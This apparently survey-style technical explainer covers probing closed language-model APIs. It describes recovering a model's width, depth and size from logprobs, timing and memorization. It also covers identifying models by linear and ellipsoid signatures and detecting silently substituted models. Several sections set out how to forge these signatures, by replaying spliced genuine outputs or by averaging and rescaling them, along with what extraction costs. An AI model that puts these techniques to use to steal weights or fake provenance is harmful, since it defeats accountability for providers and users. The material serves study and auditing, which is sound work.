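The choice of prompt matters more than the temperature. For one good prompt, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability at temperature 1 and 14% at temperature 2. For a poor prompt, the figures were 95% and 34%, so the other tokens were too rare to collect without many queries.

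So many draws are necessary because a token has to appear for every prompt to be in the common set. Suppose that 50,000 tokens are equally likely and the attacker uses 5,000 prompts. After 426,000 draws from one prompt, the chance that a particular token hasn't appeared is 1 in 5,000. The chance that it has appeared for all 5,000 prompts, after that many draws from each, is only 37%, so the common set would have about 18,400 tokens. A common set of 4,100, just enough for a width of 4,096, would still take about 380,000 draws per prompt. Deleting the most difficult prompts, as in step 3, reduces the number of draws needed.

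The last step, reading the width d from the singular values, is also harder than in 2024. The singular values fall sharply at d when the logit vectors are nearly complete, but they decline smoothly in NightVision's tables, so Ellis and colleagues look for the point where the curve bends most. For OLMo-3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, their program narrowed the search to between 3,585 and 4,730 and then found the bend within a few positions of the true width.

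The attack was tested on 32 open models with widths from 576 to 4,096, after being tuned on seven others. The average error in the width was 23%. The estimate was within 10% for 12 models and exact for 4 of them. For a model with a width of 4,096, a 23% error is 942, which is too large to distinguish it from Qwen2.5-7B (width 3,584) or Llama 3.2 3B (width 3,072).

Most of the large errors seem to come from too few draws. The worst cases, with errors of 49% to 64%, were all dense models (which use all their weights for every token). For Llama 3.1 8B, the program placed the bend between 1,655 and 3,077, below the true width of 4,096, even with a million draws per prompt. Estimates improved steadily with more draws, and narrower models needed fewer draws.

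For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the average error was 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that using fewer weights per token makes the pattern appear sooner. But smaller widths could explain much of the difference, since the mixture-of-experts models in their list have widths of 1,024 to 2,048, while many of the dense ones have 4,096.

Cost is the main practical limit. Reducing the error typically took around 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The full experiment uses 20 billion draws per model, which would take 231 days at 1,000 draws per second.

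Ellis and colleagues estimate that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as the older attack, which reads only the top logprob. This comparison favors NightVision because it assumes the older attack recovers logits for the entire vocabulary, when finding the width alone would take slightly more than d tokens. For OLMo-2 7B, with d = 4,096 and v = 100,352, recovering only those logits would cut the older attack's cost by a factor of about 24.

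NightVision also can't measure the width of a model whose API returns no logprobs. Zhang and colleagues reported that the APIs for the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already returned none.

### Estimating depth and size from response times

Width alone is a poor indicator of a model's total size. OLMo-2-1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a width of 2,048, but the first has 1.5 billion parameters and the second has 30.5 billion. The second part of NightVision therefore uses response times to estimate the number of layers and then the number of parameters.

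The attacker sends very long prompts and asks for a single token, so that the server spends nearly all its time reading the prompt. In each layer, the attention mechanism compares every token of the prompt with every other. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, the response time is then roughly

T ≈ β·L·ℓ²·d + α,

where β and α depend on the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues fit β and α on open models whose architecture they know. They then time the target model, insert their estimate of d and solve for L.

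To get the number of parameters, they assume that the target is built like a Llama model. With Llama 3 8B's proportions, this gives about

2vd + 13Ld².

For Llama 3.1 8B, with v = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, the formula gives 8.03 billion, which is correct.

An error in the estimated width d affects both results because the response time determines only the product of L and d. If the estimate of d is 23% too low, the estimate of L will be 30% too high, and the 13Ld² term will be 23% too low.

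When Ellis and colleagues used the true widths, the average error for models with at least 3 billion parameters was about 50% for both depth and size. Some estimates were much better, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had errors of 16% for depth and 14% for size. When they used NightVision's own width estimates on a set of larger models, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for size.

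Unlike the width estimates, these barely improve with more queries, and 10 million tokens are enough. The remaining errors come from models that don't fit the formula:

- Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters often had errors above 100%, because attention doesn't dominate their response times.
- Two Granite models accept only 4,096 tokens, which is too short for the ℓ² term to dominate.
- The Qwen 3.5 models need a different β, because some of their layers take time proportional to ℓ instead of ℓ².

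A real attacker would probably do worse than Ellis and colleagues, who ran each model on its own GPU, one request at a time. A commercial service handles many customers at once and may spread a model over several machines. They also chose the prompt lengths using each model's actual dimensions, and took proportions for the size formula from published specifications where they could. An attacker would have neither the dimensions nor the specifications of a secret model. They tested one complication by fitting the formula on one type of GPU and timing the target on another. The errors stayed at about 50% after they corrected for the difference in speed, but this correction requires timing other models on the target's hardware.

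### Estimating size from text alone

An API that returns only text hides the logits, but the text still reflects how much the model has memorized. *Hamlet* and the Bible appear many times in the training data of nearly every large model, and larger models memorize such texts more accurately. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses this to estimate a model's minimum parameter count.

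Nikolić takes fragments of 37 popular texts, from 4 to 24 tokens long, and asks a model for the next word. For each text and length, Nikolić records the share of correct answers, both with and without subtracting the model's accuracy on four obscure texts. Principal component analysis reduces the resulting 444 numbers to a single score for each model. For 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size grew exponentially with this score. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

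Halving the predicted size gives a lower bound. A second method tests whether one model is more accurate than another across the 37 texts. If the target beats an open model with 111 billion parameters, it probably has at least that many. About 91% of these verdicts were correct among the dense models. The final bound is the higher of the two results.

The size of mixture-of-experts models is harder to estimate because they use only part of their weights for each token. The lower bounds were correct for all 16 that Nikolić tested, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, the formula predicted 302 billion. Halving this gave a bound of 151 billion, only 25 billion below the true size.

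Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models. The table shows some of the results, in billions of parameters.

| Model | Lower bound | Size predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 405 | 638 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 217 | 435 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 |
| GPT-4o | 111 | 139 |
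| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 17 |

Nobody outside the companies can check these numbers, but they mostly put each company's larger and smaller products in the expected order. The repeated values of 405 and 111 are the sizes of open models used for comparison, so two closed models with the same bound may differ in size.

The method assumes that how well a model remembers popular texts depends mainly on its size. The models largely agree on which popular texts are easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for obscure texts. This is some evidence that they have at least seen the popular texts in similar proportions. But a model trained not to recite books would look smaller than it is, and one trained for longer might look larger. Nikolić's tests exclude models whose reasoning can't be switched off, because reasoning before answering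 could raise their scores.

Size estimates depend heavily on the test used. Li (2026) instead asks models 1,400 obscure factual questions, on the grounds that facts take up space in the weights. According to Nikolić, Li's method puts OpenAI's GPT mini model at 137 billion parameters, while Nikolić's own lower bound is 12 billion. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, since one is an estimate and the other a minimum, but the two methods disagree on whether size rose or fell from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5. Li's estimate falls by more than half, which Nikolić attributes to the newer model refusing more questions, while Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion.

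Text-only estimates are far cheaper than NightVision's. Nikolić's method uses 123,000 prompts per model, or a few million tokens. Text-only estimates also allow a rough check on the 2024 results. Finlayson and colleagues estimated a width of 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A Llama-like model with that width, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 would have about 7.8 billion parameters. Nikolić's lower bound of 9 billion is slightly higher, and his formula predicts 17 billion. More layers, a mixture-of-experts design or a change in the model between 2024 and 2026 could explain the gap.

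## Identifying a model from the geometry of its outputs

The d-dimensional subspace that reveals a model's width also differs from model to model, so it can show which model produced an output. The outputs of almost all current models also lie on a curved surface inside that subspace, a second constraint that is much harder to imitate. Testing for either constraint requires far more logprobs per step than a top-20 list contains.

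### The linear signature

A model's last layer, W, determines the subspace in which all its logit vectors lie. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues proposed using this subspace as a signature. The verifier collects at least d full outputs from a known model, then tries to write the disputed output as a weighted sum of them. If the best fit has almost no error, the output lies in the model's subspace.

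One test used Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers published its weights at many points during training. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint's subspace, but not those of the checkpoints before and after it or of other Pythia models. The verifier doesn't need to know the prompt, because a model's outputs for all prompts lie in the same subspace. A chance match is very unlikely, since two unrelated subspaces of this size usually meet only at the origin when v is at least 2d.

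The subspace can also hint at what kind of update a provider has made:

| What changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No update |
| The logits, but not the subspace | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| The logits, and the subspace in a few directions | A LoRA update, which adds a low-rank matrix to the weights |
| The logits and the whole subspace | Full fine-tuning |

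Finlayson and colleagues leave an efficient method for recognizing the LoRA case to future work. They also note that the test is one-sided, because a company that secretly resells an open model can fine-tune it slightly, and the subspaces will no longer match.

A match is also easy to fake. In the previous section's tiny model, with d = 2 and four tokens, C's logit is always A's plus B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's. Someone who knows these two rules can choose any logits for A and B, such as 1.7 and −0.4, and compute 1.3 for C and 3.8 for D. The result passes the linear test even if the model could never produce it. For a real model, a forger needs about d full outputs, the same data that reveals the width. They can then replace a different model's output with the closest vector in the target's subspace.

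### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

The normalization layer just before W rules out most of these forgeries. With RMSNorm, it works as follows:

1. The body of the network produces a vector of d numbers, which can have any length.
2. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so every vector comes out with length √d. Rescaling that length to 1 makes the arithmetic simpler. The vectors now all lie on the surface of a sphere.
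3. The normalization layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight and sometimes adds a learned bias.
4. The last layer multiplies the result by W. Steps 3 and 4 together stretch, rotate and possibly shift the sphere, which turns it into an ellipsoid.

In the tiny model, the sphere is a circle. If the hidden state is (h₁, h₂), then h₁² + h₂² = 1. A's logit is h₁ and B's is h₂, so their squares must also sum to 1. C's logit is h₁ + h₂ and D's is 2h₁ − h₂, which gives

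5C² − 2CD + 2D² = 9,

the equation of a tilted ellipse. The forged output breaks the rule, since 1.7² + 0.4² = 3.05.

With LayerNorm, the ellipsoid has one fewer dimension. Carlini and colleagues described the ellipsoid in 2024 as a way to narrow down the weights in W. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026; first posted October 2025) uses it to identify models and calls it the ellipse signature.

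### The distance test

To check an output, a verifier needs W and the normalization layer's weights and bias, but neither the prompt nor the rest of the model. The test has three steps:

1. Subtract the average logprob from every logprob, which removes ln Z.
2. Undo the last layer by least squares, then undo the bias and the weights of the normalization layer. This recovers the normalized hidden state.
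3. Measure its length. The difference from 1 is the output's distance from the ellipsoid.

Suppose the tiny model's hidden state is (0.6, 0.8). The logprobs of A to D are −1.661, −1.461, −0.861 and −1.861. C's logprob is 0.6 above B's, so h₁ = 0.6, and 0.8 above A's, so h₂ = 0.8. The length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the distance is 0. The forged output gives a hidden state of (1.7, −0.4), which has a length of 1.75 and a distance of 0.75.

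Finlayson and colleagues ran the test on four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT OSS 20B, and on the second-to-last training checkpoint of Olmo 2. They first forged the linear signatures by moving each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, using the tokens that all the vocabularies share. They then measured each output's distance from the target model's ellipsoid. The model that generated the outputs always had the smallest distance by several orders of magnitude, even between the two versions of Olmo 2.

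The experiment shows that the ellipsoid separates closely related models when the verifier has good data, but not how large the distances would be for logprobs from a commercial service, which are rounded and vary between runs.

Temperature changes the result predictably if the server applies it before computing the logprobs. At T = 0.5, every logit doubles, so if the normalization layer has no bias, every recovered hidden state has a length of 2 instead of 1. A verifier who sees the same wrong length at every step can still recognize the model.

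### What it costs to forge

Anyone can produce outputs on an open model's ellipsoid, because the weights are public. For a closed model, a forger would first have to find the ellipsoid. Its equation has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients for the shape and d more for the position of the centre, or d(d + 3)/2 in total. Each output supplies one equation for these coefficients, so finding the ellipsoid takes 5 outputs for the tiny model and about 8.4 million for a model with d = 4,096. With fewer outputs, many ellipsoids pass through all the known points, and the forger can't tell which is right.

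Collecting the outputs is expensive because each one needs logprobs for about d tokens, while an API returns only a few per query. The number of queries therefore grows slightly faster than d³. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at OpenAI's prices of September 2025:

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
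| A 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering babbage-002's last layer, which is enough to forge the linear signature, would cost $12. Recovering the ellipsoid costs about 90 times as much. The width of 4,650 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is an upper limit, and if the true width is 4,096, the cost falls to about $100,000. All these estimates assume that a user can use logit bias to read any token's logprob. OpenAI blocked that method in 2024, well before these estimates, so the real costs were probably higher.

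The computation is a bigger obstacle than the price. Solving n equations in n unknowns takes roughly n³ steps. Here n is about d²/2, so the time grows with d⁶, and doubling the width d multiplies it by 64. At d = 4,096, storing the equations at 8 bytes per number would take about 560 terabytes. The researchers timed their program on ellipsoids with 8 to 256 dimensions, using 64 CPUs, and extrapolated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. They offer this only as a rough guide. An attacker with thousands of such machines could finish much sooner if the work can be divided among them.

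The extraction works on small models. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered W for Pythia-14M, up to a rotation. Finlayson and colleagues extracted the ellipsoid of a one-million-parameter model with d = 64, and the bias, stretch and rotation they recovered closely matched the true values.

Normalization layers add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves every hidden state slightly inside the sphere. With such data, the older fitting method sometimes produced a surface that wasn't an ellipsoid, so the new method considers only ellipsoids. The effect of ε shrinks as models grow, so ε gives large models little protection.

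Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to produce new points on an ellipsoid without fitting it first, but they can't rule one out. They therefore call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable.

### A protocol for disputed outputs

It is easy to check an output against a known ellipsoid but hard to find an unknown one. Finlayson and colleagues compare this to a message authentication code, a standard tool in cryptography. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the tag. In the language model's case, the ellipsoid is the key, the logprobs are the message, and the logprobs' position on the ellipsoid serves as the tag.

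One proposed use of the ellipsoid is as evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose the law requires AI companies to give the parameters of their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. A user receives a harmful answer, saves it with its logprobs and sues, and the company denies that its model wrote the answer. The third party measures how far each logprob vector is from the company's ellipsoid. If the distances are close to zero, the logprobs almost certainly came from the model. The company doesn't have to reveal the rest of its weights or any hidden prompt.

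One weakness of the protocol is that both sides have to trust the third party, because anyone who knows the ellipsoid can also forge outputs on it.

**Replayed outputs.** The signature covers each step separately, so a user could save thousands of genuine logprob vectors and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out any text, and every vector would still pass. One defence is to give the verifier a database of everything the model has produced, which would be costly for a large service. Another is to check whether the later vectors fit the text that supposedly came before them, using an inverter, which predicts the preceding text from logprobs. This should catch crude splices, but it may miss careful ones because even the best inverters make many mistakes.

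Cryptographers usually want the best known attack to take around 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that takes d⁶ steps needs only 2⁷² when d = 4,096, and a better algorithm could reduce this further. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, propose a stronger signature that uses only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. A last layer with d columns can produce only a small share of all possible orders. For seven tokens and d = 3, a random matrix can produce 352 of the 5,040 orders. They prove that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard.

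NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and typical cases may be easier. But when the researchers tried to forge a random matrix with 128 tokens and d = 64, their program usually failed to fit more than 50 rankings. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the fitted matrices could produce any of 2,000 new rankings from the original matrix. The proof covers forging a last layer. For both rankings and ellipsoids, it is unknown whether someone could forge a single output without one.

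A provider can easily avoid identification by fine-tuning the model, adding noise to the logprobs or no longer returning them. In the ranking experiments, one training step that changed no weight by more than 0.00012 made all the tested full rankings impossible for the updated model. Both signatures can therefore help prove where an output came from, but they won't identify a model whose provider is trying to hide it. A provider could also register one ellipsoid and serve a model with another. Spot checks by the third party would reveal this, since all the served model's outputs would fail. Honest providers would have to register a new ellipsoid whenever an update changed the last layer.

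A provider that cooperates with the protocol could instead attach a standard digital signature to each response. That would give cryptographic security, cover the text itself and work without logprobs. The ellipse signature's advantage is that models already have it, so it could identify the source of logprobs saved years ago, even if the provider never intended to sign its outputs.

### What truncation does to the test

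The distance test needs enough logprobs to determine the hidden state. A response with k logprobs gives k equations for the hidden state's d entries, k − 1 from the gaps between tokens and one from ln Z. With k = 20 and d = 4,096, infinitely many hidden states satisfy the 20 equations. Unless the gaps are extreme, some of these hidden states have a length of exactly 1, so the verifier can no longer tell whether the output is on the surface.

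The surface of a d-dimensional ellipsoid becomes a filled region when an observer sees fewer than d coordinates. Similarly, the shadow of a hollow ball is a filled disc, and each point inside the disc could come from the front or the back of the ball. The observer can then check only whether an output is inside the region. An output outside it can't have come from the model, but one inside it could have come from this model or many others.

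Suppose the tiny model's API reports only A and C, and the verifier uses the gap between them, which equals h₂. The genuine model can produce any gap between −1 and 1, so a gap of 1.5 would fail. The forged output passes because its gap of −0.4 is also produced by the genuine hidden state (0.917, −0.4).

The inside-or-outside check is very weak when k is much smaller than d. Suppose d is 4,096, the hidden states are spread evenly over the sphere, and the verifier always sees the logits of the same 20 tokens. After a change of coordinates that turns the filled region into a ball of radius 1, a typical genuine output is √(20/4,096) ≈ 0.07 from the centre. Another model's outputs could be more than ten times as far from the centre and still pass. The exact figure would differ for real top-20 lists, which contain the highest logits rather than a fixed set of tokens.

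The linear test loses even this check, because a subspace has no edge. Any 20 logits fit a typical 4,096-dimensional subspace.

Collecting more steps of text doesn't solve the problem, because each step adds 20 equations but also a new hidden state with 4,096 unknowns. The verifier would need more logprobs from the same step. If logit bias affects the reported logprobs, they could use it to read 19 new gaps each time they repeat the prompt, and would need 216 queries to reach 4,096.

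A top-k list also implies that every unlisted token has a lower logit than the listed ones, which gives v − k inequalities. In experiments that used only the order of tokens, Finlayson and colleagues took 100 rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia-70M, with d = 512, and looked for the shortest top-k list that another last layer couldn't have produced. Fewer than 100 tokens were enough to rule out an unrelated random matrix. Related models required longer lists, and the length increased with similarity.

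They also tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, with d = 4,096, against the model's instruction-tuned version. Ruling out that version took a list of 2,481 tokens. A verifier who has the logprobs as well as the order should need no more than that. So a list somewhat shorter than d can rule out a closely related model, but 20 tokens are probably far too few.

### What rounding adds

Even with enough logprobs, rounding moves genuine outputs slightly off the ellipsoid, so the verifier must allow some tolerance. The tolerance needed depends on the number of logprobs, because least squares averages out rounding errors only when there are more equations than unknowns.

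As an illustration, take d = 4,096, a last layer with random entries, logits with a standard deviation of 2, and rounding to multiples of 0.125, as in BF16. The typical errors are then about:

| Logprobs per step | Error in the recovered hidden state | Error in its length |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 8,192 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.006% |

Real last layers would probably do worse, because some directions barely affect the logits, and undoing W magnifies the errors in those directions.

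Rounding also makes it harder to extract the ellipsoid. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added random noise to the logits of a toy model with d = 64. The attack recovered the correct width at every noise level, even when the noise was about as large as the logits. But the error in the weights recovered from the ellipsoid grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.000003 at a noise level of 0.0001 to 0.036 at a noise level of 1. Rounding should therefore leave the linear signature easy to copy but make the ellipsoid harder for both forgers and verifiers to recover accurately.

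However, the tolerance allows an easier kind of forgery that doesn't require finding the ellipsoid. A forger can subtract the mean from each of two genuine outputs and average the results. The average stays in the subspace but falls inside the ellipsoid, just as the midpoint of a straight line between two cities is underground. If the ellipsoid is centred on the origin, multiplying the average by the right number brings it back to the surface. That number is between 1 and 1.41 if the two hidden states are at most 90° apart.

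About 30 guesses cover this range with a tolerance of 0.6%, and about 3,000 cover it with a tolerance of 0.006%. If a verifier answers unlimited queries, a forger could therefore find the right multiple by trial and error. A long text is still hard to fake in a single attempt, because a forger would have to guess correctly 20 times in a row for a 20-token text.

### What a provider would have to release

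For the distance test to work, a provider would have to return more than d logprobs at each step, and preferably at least 2d if it rounds its logits to BF16. If d is 4,096, then 2d is 8,192 logprobs, which take up about 33 kilobytes per token at four bytes each. The provider would also have to disclose any temperature or other adjustment that affects the logprobs, and give the verifier W and the normalization layer's parameters.

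A provider could store the logprobs instead of giving them to every customer, and release them to the third party only in a dispute. The user would then have to trust the provider to store the right ones.

A provider could use token rankings to publish a signature without revealing any probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues found that full rankings reveal an approximate copy of W, but a shorter list can identify the model without revealing it. For Olmo 3 8B, the list would need around 2,500 tokens per step to distinguish the model from its instruction-tuned version, about 125 times OpenAI's limit of 20.

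## Detecting a changed or substituted model

Testing an ellipse signature takes more than d logprobs from a single step, because the verifier has to solve for an unknown hidden state. A verifier who can choose the prompt can instead send it to both the service and a reference, then compare the responses. If both run the same model, the hidden state is the same apart from noise, so the verifier doesn't need to solve for it. One number that differs by more than the noise is enough to show a mismatch, although it doesn't show which model is answering.

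The choice of reference determines which question the comparison answers:

| Question | Reference | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed? | The service's own earlier responses | Any user |
| Is it the open-weight model that the provider names? | The public weights, run by the verifier | Anyone who can run the model |
| Does it run at the promised precision, or on the promised hardware? | The same weights, run in several configurations | Anyone who can run the model in those configurations |

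A service can pass one check and fail another. If a provider has served a 4-bit version of a model since the first day, its responses will look stable over time but won't match those of the full-precision model. A provider that moves an unchanged model to new GPUs may set off a change detector.

### What one logprob is worth

Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and its replacement gives it 0.31. A user who receives only text has to draw many tokens from each model and compare the counts. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing the difference, the number of draws from each model is about

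n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 0.01² ≈ 33,000.

With logprobs, the user sees −1.204 from one model and −1.171 from the other. If the readings are precise, one response from each model is enough to detect the gap of 0.033. Run-to-run noise slightly raises the number of responses needed. In the BF16 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, the top token's probability had a standard deviation of up to about 0.005, which corresponds to 0.017 in the logprob of a token with probability 0.30. By the same kind of calculation, the user would then need about four responses from each model.

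Coarse rounding of logits can hide the gap completely. If only this token's logit has changed, it has risen by 0.047, and the rise in ln Z accounts for the rest. A server that rounds logits to steps of 0.125 returns a different value only if the logit crossed a rounding boundary as it rose, which happens 38% of the time. Otherwise, if there is no noise, the server returns the same response as before, however often the user repeats the request.

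However, a real update usually moves many logits. If 20 listed tokens each have an independent 38% chance of crossing a rounding boundary, the chance that none crosses is less than 1 in 10,000. A verifier should therefore compare every logprob in the response, not only the top one.

### Tracking average logprobs

Chauvin and colleagues built a change detector, logprob tracking, that needs only one token of output per request. It sends the one-letter prompt "x", records the top-k logprobs and compares N recent responses with N earlier ones:

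1. For each token that appears in any response, calculate its average logprob in each group.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
3. Pool the 2N responses, shuffle them into two random groups of N and recalculate S. Repeat this many times.
4. If very few shuffles give an S as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

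The shuffles show how large S can get by chance, so the test needs few assumptions about the noise. In the six-token model, raising C's logit from 0 to 0.5 gives an S of 0.054, even though a k = 2 response doesn't include C.

The TinyChange benchmark was built to measure how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290. Some versions have had 1 to 512 steps of fine-tuning, each on a single conversation, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The fine-tuning data came from conversations with GPT-4, which resemble text that the models already produce, so these changes are hard to notice. Other versions are missing some of their weights, from 0.1% upwards, or have random noise in every weight.

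The next table compares logprob tracking with two text-based methods. One asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU exam. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares samples of longer text. AUC is the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

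| Method | Input and output tokens per test | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 28 and 20 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 210,000 and 9,900 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 29,000 and 20,000 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume $3 per million input tokens, $12 per million output tokens and one response to each prompt every hour. Collecting the ten responses on each side of a test therefore takes ten hours. Logprob tracking isn't clearly more accurate than the algebra questions, since the intervals overlap, but it costs over 2,000 times less.

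Logprob tracking is also more sensitive to small changes and could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only 0.1% of a model's weights were missing, while the algebra questions reached it at about 6% and model equality testing at half. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect because it changes the weights so little. In one small model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one step of full fine-tuning.

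The main restriction is that the API must return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Each endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also make monitoring more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Even with this minimum, hourly monitoring would cost under $2 a year at the prices above.

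They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

Most of these changes are unconfirmed. Nebius and Lambda declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one alarm probably had a harmless cause, since the token names changed but the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests an update to the tokenizer. But the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0, meaning that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would miss most small updates, so the count is poor evidence of how often providers fine-tune their models slightly.

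### Why ties reveal small changes

Most APIs return only text, and the example above shows that counting random tokens is slow. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that avoids this problem by looking for prompts after which two tokens are tied as the most likely to come next. These prompts are called border inputs.

Suppose two tokens are far ahead of all the others and their logits differ by g. At temperature T, the server draws the leading token with probability

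p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

If an update changes g by a small amount Δ, then p changes by about p(1 − p)Δ/T. A single draw has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the signal-to-noise ratio of one draw is

√(p(1 − p)) × Δ/T.

At an exact tie, p is 0.5 and the ratio is Δ/(2T), which grows without limit as T approaches 0. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as T falls, so the ratio goes to 0. The table shows the leading token's probability before and after an update with Δ = 0.01.

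| Temperature | Tokens tied | One token ahead by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 52.5% → 52.7% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 73.1% → 75.0% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 99.995% → 99.998% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 0.001, a tiny update to the weights turns an even mix of two output tokens into a single token, and a few samples are enough to detect the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of tied tokens and almost every direction in which the weights could change.

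Exact ties between logits would almost never happen with perfect arithmetic, but they are common on real servers. The researchers attribute this to rounding and run-to-run noise. Rounding can give two close logits the same value, and noise can then make the server alternate between the two tokens even at temperature 0. The noise also limits the method, because an update that is small compared with it may barely change how often each token is returned.

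To find border inputs, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then draws 50 reference responses for each of five border inputs. Each later check draws three responses per input and compares the mix of tokens with the reference. One input wouldn't be enough, because even if the model hasn't changed, an input split evenly between two tokens gives the same token three times 25% of the time. All five inputs do this only 0.1% of the time.

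On a version of TinyChange with nine open models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 for $67. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the model had been changed by only a single fine-tuning step. B3IT costs more than logprob tracking mainly because each check takes 15 requests instead of one.

Border inputs were also easy to find on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tried 2,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input for 76% of them, or 78% if they allowed the model to produce some reasoning first. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because users can't see the first token the model writes.

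Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. In January 2026, the provider redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters.

As the temperature falls towards 0, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but at exactly 0 it jumps to a different value. Chauvin reports this across 93 endpoints in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* and has no explanation for a jump of this size. A verifier should therefore keep the temperature fixed, because changing it from 0.0001 to 0 could look like a change of model.

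### Comparing samples of text

A change detector can't show whether a provider served the right model to begin with. A verifier needs samples from the named model to check that. Gao and colleagues collect texts from the API and from the public weights, using the same prompts, and count the positions at which two texts have the same token. If the models are the same, two API texts should agree as often as an API text and one from the public weights.

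Suppose two reference texts agree at 12 positions on average, as do two API texts, but an API text and a reference text agree at only 10. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. It would be close to 0 if both sets of texts came from the same model.

In simulations with 25 prompts, ten texts per prompt and at most 50 tokens per text, the test had a median power (chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The differences included 4-bit and 8-bit weights and a watermark. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always distinguished models from different families, but it told Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

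Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11 endpoints, even though they accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the public weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, though the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

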